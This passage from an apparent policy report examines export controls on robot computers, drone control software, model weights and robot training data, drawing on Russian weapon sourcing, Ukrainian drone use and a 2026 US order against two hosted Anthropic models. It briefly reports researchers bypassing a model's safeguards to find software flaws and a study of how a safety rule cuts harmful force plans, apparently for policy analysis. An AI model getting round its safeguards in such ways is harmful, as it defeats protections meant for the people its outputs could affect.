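NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Thor Regulatory Compliance and Safety Guide* (2025) also places a related product, a Thor computer for cars, outside the advanced-chip entries. It lists the computer under 4A994, which by itself requires a licence for only a few destinations. Other rules still apply, including the near-total ban on such exports to Russia and the restrictions on military users in China. According to Waveshare, NVIDIA also prohibits sales of the Jetson kit to Russia, Belarus, Iran and several other places.

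The November 2026 changes do not seem to affect any of this, because none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists alters the scoring formula or the 4,800 limit.

### What a lower limit would do

BIS could bring robot computers under export controls by lowering the limit for chips outside data centres. The scores used for this table are approximate and come from the makers' published speeds. Each row adds to the one above it.

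| Limit | Robot computers it would add | Ordinary products it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 (current) | None of the Jetson modules | NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card |
| 4,000 | Jetson T5000 | RTX 4090D, the version for China |
| 2,400 | Jetson T4000 | PlayStation 5 Pro |
| 1,000 | Jetson AGX Orin | Mid-range gaming cards |
| 400 | Jetson Orin NX | Many new laptops |

A limit of 4,000 would cover the T5000 and few other products, so it would do fairly well on the separability test but badly on necessity and replacement. A robot maker could use two T4000s instead, because the rule scores each chip separately and the density test does not apply to them. Their combined speed is slightly higher than that of one T5000. Splitting the work between two modules is inconvenient and uses more power, but a robot the size of a person has room for both.

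Soldiers also don't need a module as powerful as the T5000 for the uses they have found so far. Investigators identified an older NVIDIA module, the Jetson TX2, in Russia's Lancet attack drone. It scores about 21, so BIS would need a limit well below the score of a recent smartphone to cover it. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in the V2U, a newer Russian drone that can pick out targets by itself. Even the most powerful Orin module scores only about 1,100.

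A lower limit would affect civilian buyers much more. Unitree offers Jetson Orin modules in the research versions of its robots, and Chinese carmakers use Thor computers for driver assistance. At a limit of 1,000, an American supplier would need a licence to sell a Chinese university the computer for a small delivery robot. The university might buy a Chinese chip instead. The Beijing company Horizon Robotics sells one for cars with a rated speed of 560 trillion operations per second. The RK3588, a cheap Chinese chip common in hobby computers, scores about 48, more than twice as much as the Lancet's TX2.

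The American rules on chip factories may affect Chinese robot computers more than any limit on finished modules. Many Chinese chip designers rely on factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan. Under the eCFR, a factory that makes an advanced logic chip for another company must presume that it is a data-centre chip above the limit. Before November, the factory could overcome this presumption in several ways, for instance by doing the packaging itself outside China and confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Jetson Orin's main chip has about 17 billion, so a Chinese equivalent could have qualified.

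The November rule removed some of these options for designers from countries that need a licence for advanced chips. A Chinese company could therefore find it harder to have a robot processor made abroad, even one that scores far below 4,800. BIS presented the change as a way to oversee advanced chip production and did not mention robots in its summary. If the rule does restrict robot processors, it will be because advanced chip factories are much more concentrated than the market for finished robot computers.

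### Western chips in Russian weapons

Russia is the best test of what happens when governments try to deny ordinary chips to an army. In 2022 RUSI's study *Silicon Lifeline* examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies.

Performance limits are almost irrelevant to these components. One component common in the Shahed drone is a Texas Instruments microcontroller, a small processor that also controls industrial motors. It scores about 0.01 under the formula for AI chips, and the limit is roughly half a million times higher. From February 2022, the United States and its allies therefore required licences for a widening range of chips going to Russia, regardless of their speed.

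The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan then agreed on a Common High Priority List of the goods that Russian weapons need most. The list has 50 customs codes. Its top tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits, which cover processors, memory, amplifiers and all other types. Customs codes are much broader than the entries on a control list, but they appear on shipping documents, so officials and banks can look for suspicious trade without knowing how each chip performs.

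Despite the many restrictions, Russia imported $8.8 billion of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the level before the invasion, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. Most arrived through countries that had not joined the controls, especially China.

BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other countries. The value of Russia's imports therefore overstates how many goods it received. If prices rise by 87% and spending falls by 10%, the quantity falls by about half.

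The quality of Russia's imported chips also fell, at least early on. In October 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the share of defective chips in shipments from China had risen from 2% to 40%. Russian manufacturers had to test more parts and throw many away.

Weapons makers can bear these costs. Suppose a Shahed costs $50,000, including $5,000 for imported electronics. An 87% rise in the price of the electronics adds $4,350, or just under 9%, to the cost of the drone. The army also needs very few chips compared with world production. According to RUSI, Russian production of the Kh-101 cruise missile rose from 56 in 2021 to 420 in 2023. If each missile contains 50 foreign chips, 420 missiles need 21,000, while the world's factories make around a trillion semiconductors a year. Even if Russia's civilian industry got half as many chips as before the war, the missile factories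 could still get all they needed.

The supply has continued into 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026) reports that three Kh-101s that hit Kyiv and nearby Bila Tserkva in May came from a batch made around the second quarter of that year. Vlasiuk, the sanctions commissioner, said that new batches of missiles still contained a significant share of Western parts and predicted that investigators would find some made in late 2025 or even 2026. Parts that recent would mean Russia is not just using up old stocks.

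Vlasiuk took the Shahed's continuing shift to Chinese parts as a sign of better results. Dutch parts had become noticeably rarer after Ukraine worked with the chipmaker NXP and regulators. American agencies had also shut down more than a dozen supply schemes in a year. Enforcement succeeded in these cases, but a drone with a Chinese microcontroller is about as dangerous as one with a Dutch one. The switch to Chinese parts probably caused some redesign and delay.

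Lowering the American score limit would have made little difference to this, because selling these chips to Russia already required a licence that exporters had almost no chance of getting. A lower limit could help indirectly by requiring licences for exports to the countries that chips pass through. BIS used this reasoning in November when it added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Extending that approach to microcontrollers would mean licensing parts that go into washing machines and cars across most of the world.

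### The dispute over hardware controls

*Whack-a-Chip* argues that hardware controls fail even for advanced AI chips. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, the language model that Tencent trained on NVIDIA's H20. The H20 scores about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, just below two of the 2023 rule's limits, 2,400 and 3.2. Gupta and colleagues expect chipmakers to keep producing chips just under any new limit, because the Chinese market is so valuable. NVIDIA did the same with gaming cards, replacing the RTX 4090, which scores 5,285, with the slightly slower 4090D.

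According to Gupta and colleagues, Tencent also relied on software techniques. It used a design that activates only part of the model for each word, stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, and split the model across many chips. The H20 suits this approach because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on most H100s. Gupta and colleagues add that Chinese companies get restricted chips through smugglers. They call the controls "leaky proxies" for what the government wants to limit, and expect that lowering the score limit would cost American companies a lot without solving the problem.

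The example is weaker than it looks. By the rule's own formula, the H20 offers about 15% of the H100's performance, not the three-quarters that Gupta and colleagues state. Training Hunyuan-Large took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 10,000 H20s or about 1,500 H100s for about six weeks. Tencent could afford the extra chips and electricity, but a smaller company might not be able to.

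Defenders of the controls also argue that chips still matter as software improves. Lennart Heim, one of the researchers behind the compute argument, made this case in *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model with unusually little computing. A company with more chips can use the same efficient methods and get further with them. Beyond training, the supply of chips also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

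Defenders of chip controls have the better argument about the largest AI models, where a shortage of chips is a lasting handicap. Robot policies need so little computing that Gupta and colleagues are mostly right about them. On 64 H20s, OpenVLA would take about 30 days to train instead of 14. GR00T N1 would take about four weeks on 500 H20s. A two-week delay gives no useful leverage over a military project that lasts years.

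As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues suggest that the government name the uses it considers harmful, train models for them on hardware that foreign developers can get, and measure how well the models perform. This would suit robots well because testing a robot policy would take a few dozen chips and about a month, whereas testing a language model on the scale of Hunyuan-Large would be very expensive. BIS could therefore find out whether a proposed chip limit would deny the capability before asking anyone to apply for a licence.

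## Controlling control software and trained models

Export controls on chips barely slow the training of robot policies, because it takes so little computing. A government might try to control the finished programs and weights instead, but volunteers, universities and companies have already published much of this software. An army still needs combat footage, test flights and experienced people, which are harder to get than the code.

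### What anyone can download

Robot software comes in layers. At the bottom, a program keeps the robot stable. Other programs pass messages between its parts, work out where the robot is and recognise objects. At the top, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "open the door" into movements.

| Layer | Openly published | What a military user must add | Scarcest part |
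|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Betaflight, ArduPilot, PX4 | Radio links that survive jamming | Quick feedback from the front |
| Robot operating system | ROS | Security, off-road driving, maintenance | Engineers who know the system |
| Navigation | Route-following, mapping with cameras | Positioning without satellites | Testing under real jamming |
| Target recognition and guidance | General object detectors and trackers | Images of military targets | Combat footage and test flights |
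| General robot models | OpenVLA, GR00T N1 | Training on the army's own robots and tasks | Robot data and reliability |

Flight control software is the most public layer. Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* counts 28,235 contributors to ten open-source projects. According to Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, the overwhelming majority of drones on both sides in Ukraine rely on open-source software. Betaflight runs the flight controller, and ELRS runs the radio link to the pilot. Russian developers have modified the software to cope better with Ukrainian jamming. An export control on Betaflight would now achieve nothing, since both armies have the code and people who can change it.

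ArduPilot can also fly a planned route by itself. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the drones used ArduPilot, which is nearly 20 years old. Ukraine said it had hit a third of Russia's long-range bombers. American officials gave a lower estimate of about 20 aircraft hit and 10 destroyed.

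The rest of the operation was much harder to copy than the autopilot. The security service said the operation had taken more than a year to prepare. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that it could direct the drones to the planes' weak spots.

In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, one of the project's developers explains that the team voted some years ago to keep the project and its core developers out of weaponised systems. The vote binds only the developers. ArduPilot's open-source licence allows any use and forbids people who pass the code on from adding restrictions.

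### The military version of ROS

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of open-source programs that let a robot's cameras, planners and motors exchange messages. The US military built its own version, ROS-M, which the US Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes as a collection of reusable software that government and industry developers share.

The additions show what ROS lacked for military use. *Off-road software suite to enable autonomous Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Helfrich, 2021) reports that Neya Systems contributed a program in 2021 that plans routes across rough ground. Robotics and Automation News' *US DoD selects Stratom to migrate robotic systems from ROS-1 to ROS-2* reports that the government spent nearly a decade developing ROS-M and kept tight control over the code. The government then had to pay a contractor to start moving the software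 to ROS 2, because support for the original ROS was ending in 2025.

An army that downloads ROS does not have to write basic software, but it still needs years of engineering. A licence requirement for ROS would add little to that work, because the code is already widely available. A government could still withhold the off-road planner and the engineers' help, which are not public in the same way.

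Even the military additions are hard to separate from civilian software. The US Army released the ROS-M data recorder to all ROS users. Its article *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* describes student teams using the Army's ROS-M-based driving software to steer small vehicles between chalk lines and around obstacles. The Army points out that these tasks resemble the work of its ground robots in the field.

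### How much guidance software is worth

Terminal guidance takes over from the pilot for the last part of a drone's flight, when hills or jamming often cut the radio link. In simpler systems, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. More advanced systems can recognise a type of target themselves.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from people who make and use the systems, not from controlled trials, and they probably compare guided drones with ordinary ones under heavy jamming. RUSI had estimated the month before that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, which implies a somewhat higher success rate without autonomy than Bondar's 10–20%.

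Suppose a $500 FPV drone hits its target 15% of the time, and a $100 guidance module raises this to 75%. The cost per hit is:

Without guidance: $500 ÷ 0.15 = $3,333

With guidance: $600 ÷ 0.75 = $800

Losing the software would make each hit more than four times as expensive. Tripling the price of the guided drone's motors would add $120 to the cost of the drone and $160, or 20%, to the cost of each hit. But if unguided drones hit 40% of the time, a hit without guidance costs $1,250, and losing the software raises the cost per hit by only 56%.

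Guidance software therefore does very well on the necessity test, at least where jamming is heavy. It does worse on replacement because many companies can make it. In 2025 the German-American company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. It said the kits could follow and hit a moving target from up to a kilometre away. Auterion's co-founder Lorenz Meier had earlier started the open-source flight-control project PX4. Ukrainian companies sell cheaper modules, and Russia has developed its own.

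There is clearer evidence that swarm software reduces the need for pilots than that it reduces the need for drones. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than 100 times. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. A typical mission used one scout and two bombers, and the largest had used eight drones. The software let three people do work that would otherwise have needed nine. The report gave no hit rate to compare with ordinary missions, and a typical mission's three drones are far fewer than in the large swarms that governments worry about.

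A state can already use its military list to control software for attacking vehicles without much harm to civilian users, since a drone racing pilot doesn't need it. This can keep a company in an allied country from selling the finished software to Russia. But Russian engineers have plenty of public tracking software and footage of their own, and the control can't keep them from combining the two.

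Experience also spreads through people who learn to use weapons abroad and then go home, which a software licence would not prevent. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that conflict zones are a source of practical knowledge that open-source channels cannot pass on, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and avoid countermeasures. They cite reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. They conclude that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far.

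### General models and their safeguards

A general robot model could reduce the need for that experience. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, note that vision-language-action models treat movement rather like language, predicting the next command from what the robot sees and the instructions it receives. They expect open releases from companies such as Physical Intelligence and Unitree to speed up progress. Righetti and Boulanin warn that models become more "misuse-ready" as they work on more kinds of robot, because each new use takes less engineering.

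For now, a military user would still have to train such a model on its own robot and test it thoroughly. A model that picks up a cup correctly nine times out of ten is impressive in a laboratory, but that error rate would be unacceptable for handling explosives.

Safeguards inside the model are one alternative to an export control. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, tested how much such safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. They asked three commercial models to plan the forces a robot arm should apply to a person. Some tasks were helpful, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist, and others were meant to injure. They then repeated the requests with an added rule against harming people, taken from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

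| Test | Harmful plans, before and after the rule | Helpful plans, before and after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planning pushes and twists | 53% → 19% | 50% → 38% |
| Planning grip force | 67% → about 2% | 91% → 45% |

The models dated from early 2025, the rule was crude, and no robot touched anyone. A better safeguard might interfere less with the helpful tasks. But the experiment shows why physical skills are hard to separate by purpose, since a nurse and an attacker may both need to apply a lot of force to a wrist. Anyone running published weights could also leave the rule out.

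### Encryption and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s the US State Department treated strong encryption programs as munitions. One of its tests was a simple threshold that made mass-market programs easy to export if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number.

Officials could measure key length exactly, but they set the export limit at the wrong level. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using computers at academic institutions. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption, and programmers outside the United States could write it. The control held American companies back and did less and less to keep encryption from anyone else.

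The rules also treated published code inconsistently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a printed book containing encryption programs but not of a disk containing the same programs.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code was speech and that the government could not make him ask permission to publish it.

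In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one. The judges found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no proper court review. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and did not make all software protected speech.

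The ruling did not become a lasting precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the government relaxed the rules. Later that year another appeals court also held that the free speech protection in the US Constitution's First Amendment covers source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

The free-speech case for publishing model weights is weaker than it was for Snuffle, because a programmer can read source code and learn how it works but can learn almost nothing from reading a file of several billion numbers. Bernstein's complaints about unlimited discretion and missing deadlines would still apply to a badly designed licence requirement for publishing weights.

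Robot controls could also follow the milder approach of the relaxed encryption rules. From 2000, developers could publish strong encryption source code if they emailed the government to say where it was. In 2021 BIS dropped that duty except for non-standard encryption. With a similar notice requirement for powerful robot models, officials would learn what was available before they wrote a control, though anyone could still download the models.

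### Gun files and image-training tools

In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, to take down its files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The group sued, and in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish the files. Several states then went to court to stop the release.

BIS took over responsibility for most of these files from the State Department in 2020. It wrote the rule that still controls published files if they are ready to load into a machine that can make a gun. A federal judge blocked the transfer, but an appeals court lifted the block in 2021.

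The definition has held because it is narrow and officials can check whether a machine can make a gun from a file without knowing why someone wrote it. The rule has been less successful at keeping people from getting the files, because old copies still circulate and designers in other countries publish new ones. Resistance fighters in Myanmar have used a printable carbine whose plans appeared online in 2020.

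An equally clear definition would be hard to write for robots. Defining the controlled software as "ready to load into a four-legged robot and make it walk" would be easy to check, but it would cover every university's trained walking policy. Defining it as "ready to load into a drone and make it attack a vehicle" would be much closer to the gun rule, but the military list already covers most such software.

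BIS tried a more technical definition for its temporary 2020 entry on software that trains neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images. The software had to do all of the following:

- let the user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface;
- adjusted the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation;
- trained the network on those examples;
- found the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

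The entry required a licence for every destination except Canada, but a developer could avoid it by leaving out one feature or splitting the work between two programs. It covered a program that trained a network to find tanks, but not the trained network by itself, because that has no interface for picking examples and does no training. The equivalent for a robot would be a control that covered the simulator used to train a walking policy but not the policy itself.

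A control on the tool makes some sense, since a buyer who has it can train networks for many different targets. But similar tools were common in open-source software by 2020, and the four conditions seem to describe one particular method. Because the entry was so narrow, it put little burden on civilian users and probably had little military effect.

### A threshold for weights

Entry 4E091, from January 2025, was the first entry on the US export control list to cover model weights directly. Its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations applied whatever the model's purpose, so developers could check from their own records whether they had reached it, without guessing whether the model might be useful to a foreign military.

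The entry left out published weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason, that nobody can contain a file's spread once it is public. The 2025 rule would therefore not have covered GR00T N1, whose weights are public, even if the rule's threshold had been a thousand times lower.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement. Both can be right if BIS abandoned the rule without finishing its formal repeal. The administration said the rule stifled American innovation. The weights control was withdrawn along with worldwide limits on chip exports,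 which were much more contentious, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of whether the definition would have worked.

### The order against two hosted models

In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted access to models whose weights had never left their developer's control. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyberdefence.

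On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended access for everyone.

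The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, foreign availability was a serious problem for the order, at least for the ability described in the report. The government was presumably also worried about what else someone might get from Fable in the same way.

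The legal definition was even weaker. The letter named two products instead of describing a technology, and it treated using a model as receiving it. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. The letter also restricted users everywhere under a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

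The government's best reply, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, is that a user can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from them. Direct access to weights, however, probably does count as releasing technology in the essay's view. A US robot laboratory may need a licence to give a controlled policy to a foreign student if weights are technology, but not if they are more like a compiled program.

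A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. According to a July 2026 bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

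R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good argument against controlling published files, but Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, and two models became unavailable worldwide within hours of the order. The order failed instead because it could not separate foreign military users from everyone else, and because its legal basis was too uncertain for other companies to know what they had to do.

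### Would China's entry catch a general model?

China's new software entry avoids some of these problems by listing types of program, but much of its scope is unclear. The Ministry of Commerce limits the entry to programs "specially designed" for "all types of legged robots", without defining that first term.

Even "all types" is ambiguous. An exporter could argue that an operating system written for one model of robot dog is not designed for all types. The ministry almost certainly means any type, because otherwise a company could avoid the control by making its software less versatile.

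Suppose a Chinese company trains one model on data from factory arms, wheeled robots and robot dogs. On an ordinary reading, the model is not specially designed for legged robots, even if it makes them walk very well. The result would probably be the same under American rules, which generally do not treat software as specially designed if its developer made it for use with both controlled and uncontrolled products and can show this from records made at the time.

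If the company then trains the model further on a particular robot dog, the new version appears to be specially designed for that robot. But the company could export the general model and let the foreign customer do that training. The entry is therefore likely to cover older, specialised software more reliably than the general models that may replace it.

Weights are a separate problem because none of the four software types mentions them. A "data collection and model training system" is the tool that produces a policy, and the policy is its output, so China's wording has the same gap as the American entry on image-training tools. There are three other ways officials might cover a walking policy:

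- as part of a robot operating system, if the maker supplies the two together;
- as know-how for controlling movement, under the technology entry;
- as data related to a controlled item, which China's Export Control Law counts as part of the item.

The choice matters because the exemption for basic research does not cover software. A university might be free to send its walking policy abroad as research know-how but need a licence if officials treat the same file as part of an operating system.

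The announcement also contains no exclusion for published software. Chinese robotics companies regularly post code and models online, and unless another rule exempts them, they may need permission to post the covered kinds after 29 December. Developers had 29 days between the announcement and that date to publish first. If the ministry wants to cover walking policies, it should name them and explain what happens to those already online.

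### Publishing some of it, or some of it later

Righetti and Boulanin propose that robotics researchers use options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They could release a project in stages, remove the most dangerous details, offer a less capable version, or give access only to people who identify themselves and explain their intended use. Companies that make DNA to order already check customers this way.

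Righetti and Boulanin would match restrictions to the risk of misuse. Research on swarms is more open to misuse than research on surgical robots, and a finished program is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. Their example risk matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 3. A documented swarm program might score 3 × 3 = 9, the highest risk, while an abstract paper on the same method might score 1 × 3 = 3. The scores are judgements, and a researcher who wants to publish has a reason to choose low ones, so they want other people involved in the assessment.

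The case for openness is strong, and they accept much of it and think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging. Open software lets researchers check each other's results and lets people in poorer universities and small companies build robots. It also helped Ukraine militarily, because the country's hundreds of small drone makers could start quickly with free flight-control software. Restricting Betaflight years earlier might have slowed the Islamic State a little, but it would also have hurt Ukraine's defense against invasion.

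The benefit of graded release depends on how long others would need to reproduce what is withheld. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the full version because of possible misuse. Two graduate students released their own version that August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and OpenAI published the full model in November. The delay gave people a few months to study the risks.

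Withholding a basic walking policy would delay a rival only briefly, because another laboratory can train one in 20 minutes once it has set up the simulator. It would inconvenience honest researchers for almost no gain. It makes more sense to withhold a tested system that finds vehicles in thermal images and tracks them through smoke, because a rival would need footage, flights and months of corrections to match it. Few civilian researchers need the whole system, and those who do could apply for access.

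None of these measures can restrict code that is already public. Righetti and Boulanin also suggest licences that forbid harmful uses, which would give a developer grounds to refuse updates or sue. The threat of a lawsuit might deter a company that sells robots internationally, but it is unlikely to deter a Russian drone unit.

### Published, installed or hosted

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can either install them on the robot or run the model on its own servers. This choice determines how much control anyone has after the sale.

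| | Published weights | Closed weights on the robot | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without a network link | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer can see how it is used | No | Only if the robot reports back | Yes |
| Developer can withdraw it | No | Can refuse updates, but the old copy may keep working | Yes, within hours |
| User can retrain it | Yes | Only by extracting the file or with the developer's tools | Only with the developer's tools |

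Hosted access gives a government the most leverage, as the Fable order showed, but it suits military robots badly. A walking policy that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If a message takes 100 milliseconds to reach a distant server and return, the robot has to issue five commands before the first reply arrives. Terminal guidance exists because drones lose their communication links. A hosted model can plan a robot's route or interpret an instruction, but the software that controls balance and the last seconds of an attack has to run on board.

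Google provides one of its Gemini Robotics models through its servers, and in 2025 it gave selected testers another that runs on the robot without a network. Selecting testers limits who gets the model file at first, but someone could try to extract the file from any robot shipped with a copy.

With closed software, officials can at least hold the seller responsible. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million to settle American charges over sales to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates. A June 2026 bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre reports that most of the case concerned sensors, but that it also involved six contracts for car-security software. Bosch's compliance staff had wrongly decided that the rule on foreign-made products covered only hardware. American officials said the rule also covered the software because Bosch's subsidiary had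 tested it on chips made with controlled American technology, and they counted testing as part of production.

A robot company that sells closed control software to a blacklisted customer could face the same kind of case, because contracts, payments and maintenance visits leave records. If the customer downloads the open-source Betaflight instead, investigators have no sales contract to use as evidence.

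## Controlling training data and remote operation

A developer can publish a robot model without publishing the recordings used to train it. A government could try to restrict access to those recordings, or to the communication links and operators used to steer robots remotely. Withholding civilian recordings would achieve little because they are plentiful and cheap to make, but combat footage is much scarcer, and some links are easy to cut off.

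### How teleoperation data is made

To collect training data, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. In one common set-up, the operator moves a pair of light "leader" arms and the robot's arms copy them. Other operators use virtual-reality controllers, or take hold of the robot and move it directly. After each attempt, someone puts the objects back and the operator starts again.

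The policy learns to imitate the operator. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the policy receives three small camera images and 14 numbers for the positions of two arms. It predicts the operator's next 30 commands, which make up one second of movement. The training program compares the prediction with the operator's actual commands and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference.

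Developers train most walking policies in simulation, so they mainly need teleoperation recordings for hands and arms. An export control on these recordings would not stop a robot dog from walking, but it might affect whether the dog can use an arm to open a door or pick up an explosive.

### What is already public

The first large collection, Open X-Embodiment, pooled recordings from many laboratories in 2023. Allshire and colleagues find it hard to use because its quality varies and its labels are inconsistent. DROID followed in 2024 with cleaner data, mostly of simple tasks such as picking up and putting down an object. The Chinese company AgiBot then released a collection more than eight times as long as DROID. Allshire and colleagues published ABC-130K in June 2026, and *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) described a still larger release that November.

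| Collection | Year | Size | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | 2.4 million recordings | 22 types |
| DROID | 2024 | 350 hours | One type of single arm |
| AgiBot World Beta | 2025 | 2,976 hours | Two-armed robot costing about $30,000 |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 3,553 hours | Two-armed station costing about $8,000 |
| AIRoA MoMa 5k | 2026 | 5,025 hours | 44 wheeled robots at five sites |

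Developers can also combine datasets. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on nine open datasets with more than 11,000 hours of demonstrations, about a third of them simulated. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted over 10,000 hours of robot data into one format and marked 135 hours as faulty, which saves other developers much of the work of converting and checking the data.

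A state that could not download any of this data could record its own. If it bought 20 of the $8,000 stations and got five usable hours a day from each, it would match the hours in ABC-130K in about 36 working days. The stations would cost $160,000, and if each recorded hour took two hours of paid work at $20 an hour, wages would add about $142,000. The total would be roughly $300,000, the price of about 600 FPV drones.

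### How much new data a trained policy needs

No public dataset covers clearing a minefield or dragging a wounded soldier out of a trench, so an army has to record such tasks itself. Public data on other tasks helps the army most if a model trained on it needs only a few new recordings to learn the military ones.

Allshire and colleagues compared robot policies trained from scratch on each job with policies first trained on 3,500 or 7,000 hours of varied tasks. They used four fiddly jobs, including taking a credit card out of a wallet. More of this earlier training produced a better policy on every job.

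Folding a cardboard box was harder, and the pretrained model never managed it. The researchers recorded 10 more hours under a strict procedure that had all the operators fold the box in much the same way, but performance reached only 24%. They then let the robot try, took over whenever it struggled, and trained it on the results. They collected two rounds of these corrections, each lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, and describe them as crucial to good performance. The new recordings totaled at most 13 hours, less than 0.4% of the length of ABC-130K.

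Other developers have collected far more data for each task. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports 532 hours of real-robot recordings for more than 12 household tasks, or up to 44 hours per task. Even a large collection does not guarantee reliability. After training on 7,000 hours, Allshire and colleagues' two best models succeeded about 70% of the time at throwing bottles into a bin, but only 1–2% at turning mugs the right way up.

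There is less evidence on moving a policy to a new robot body. In 2024 the developers of Octo, an open robot model, adapted it to six new set-ups, including a two-armed robot, with about 100 demonstrations each. The adapted policies succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 20% for policies trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. If a demonstration takes 30 seconds, 100 of them take 50 minutes. But these were arms in laboratories, and an arm on a walking robot also has to cope with a swaying body.

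### Human video and simulation

Developers can replace many of the recordings with data that is easier to collect. Ye and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the data sources that are easiest to expand tend to contain less information about how a robot should move.

People can carry a handheld gripper with a camera around an ordinary kitchen. The device records how the gripper moves but not how a robot's joints would have to move. Video from a head-mounted camera is even easier to collect, but software has to work out the hand movements and convert them into robot movements. A simulator records exact commands and can run many copies at once, but it only approximates friction and contact.

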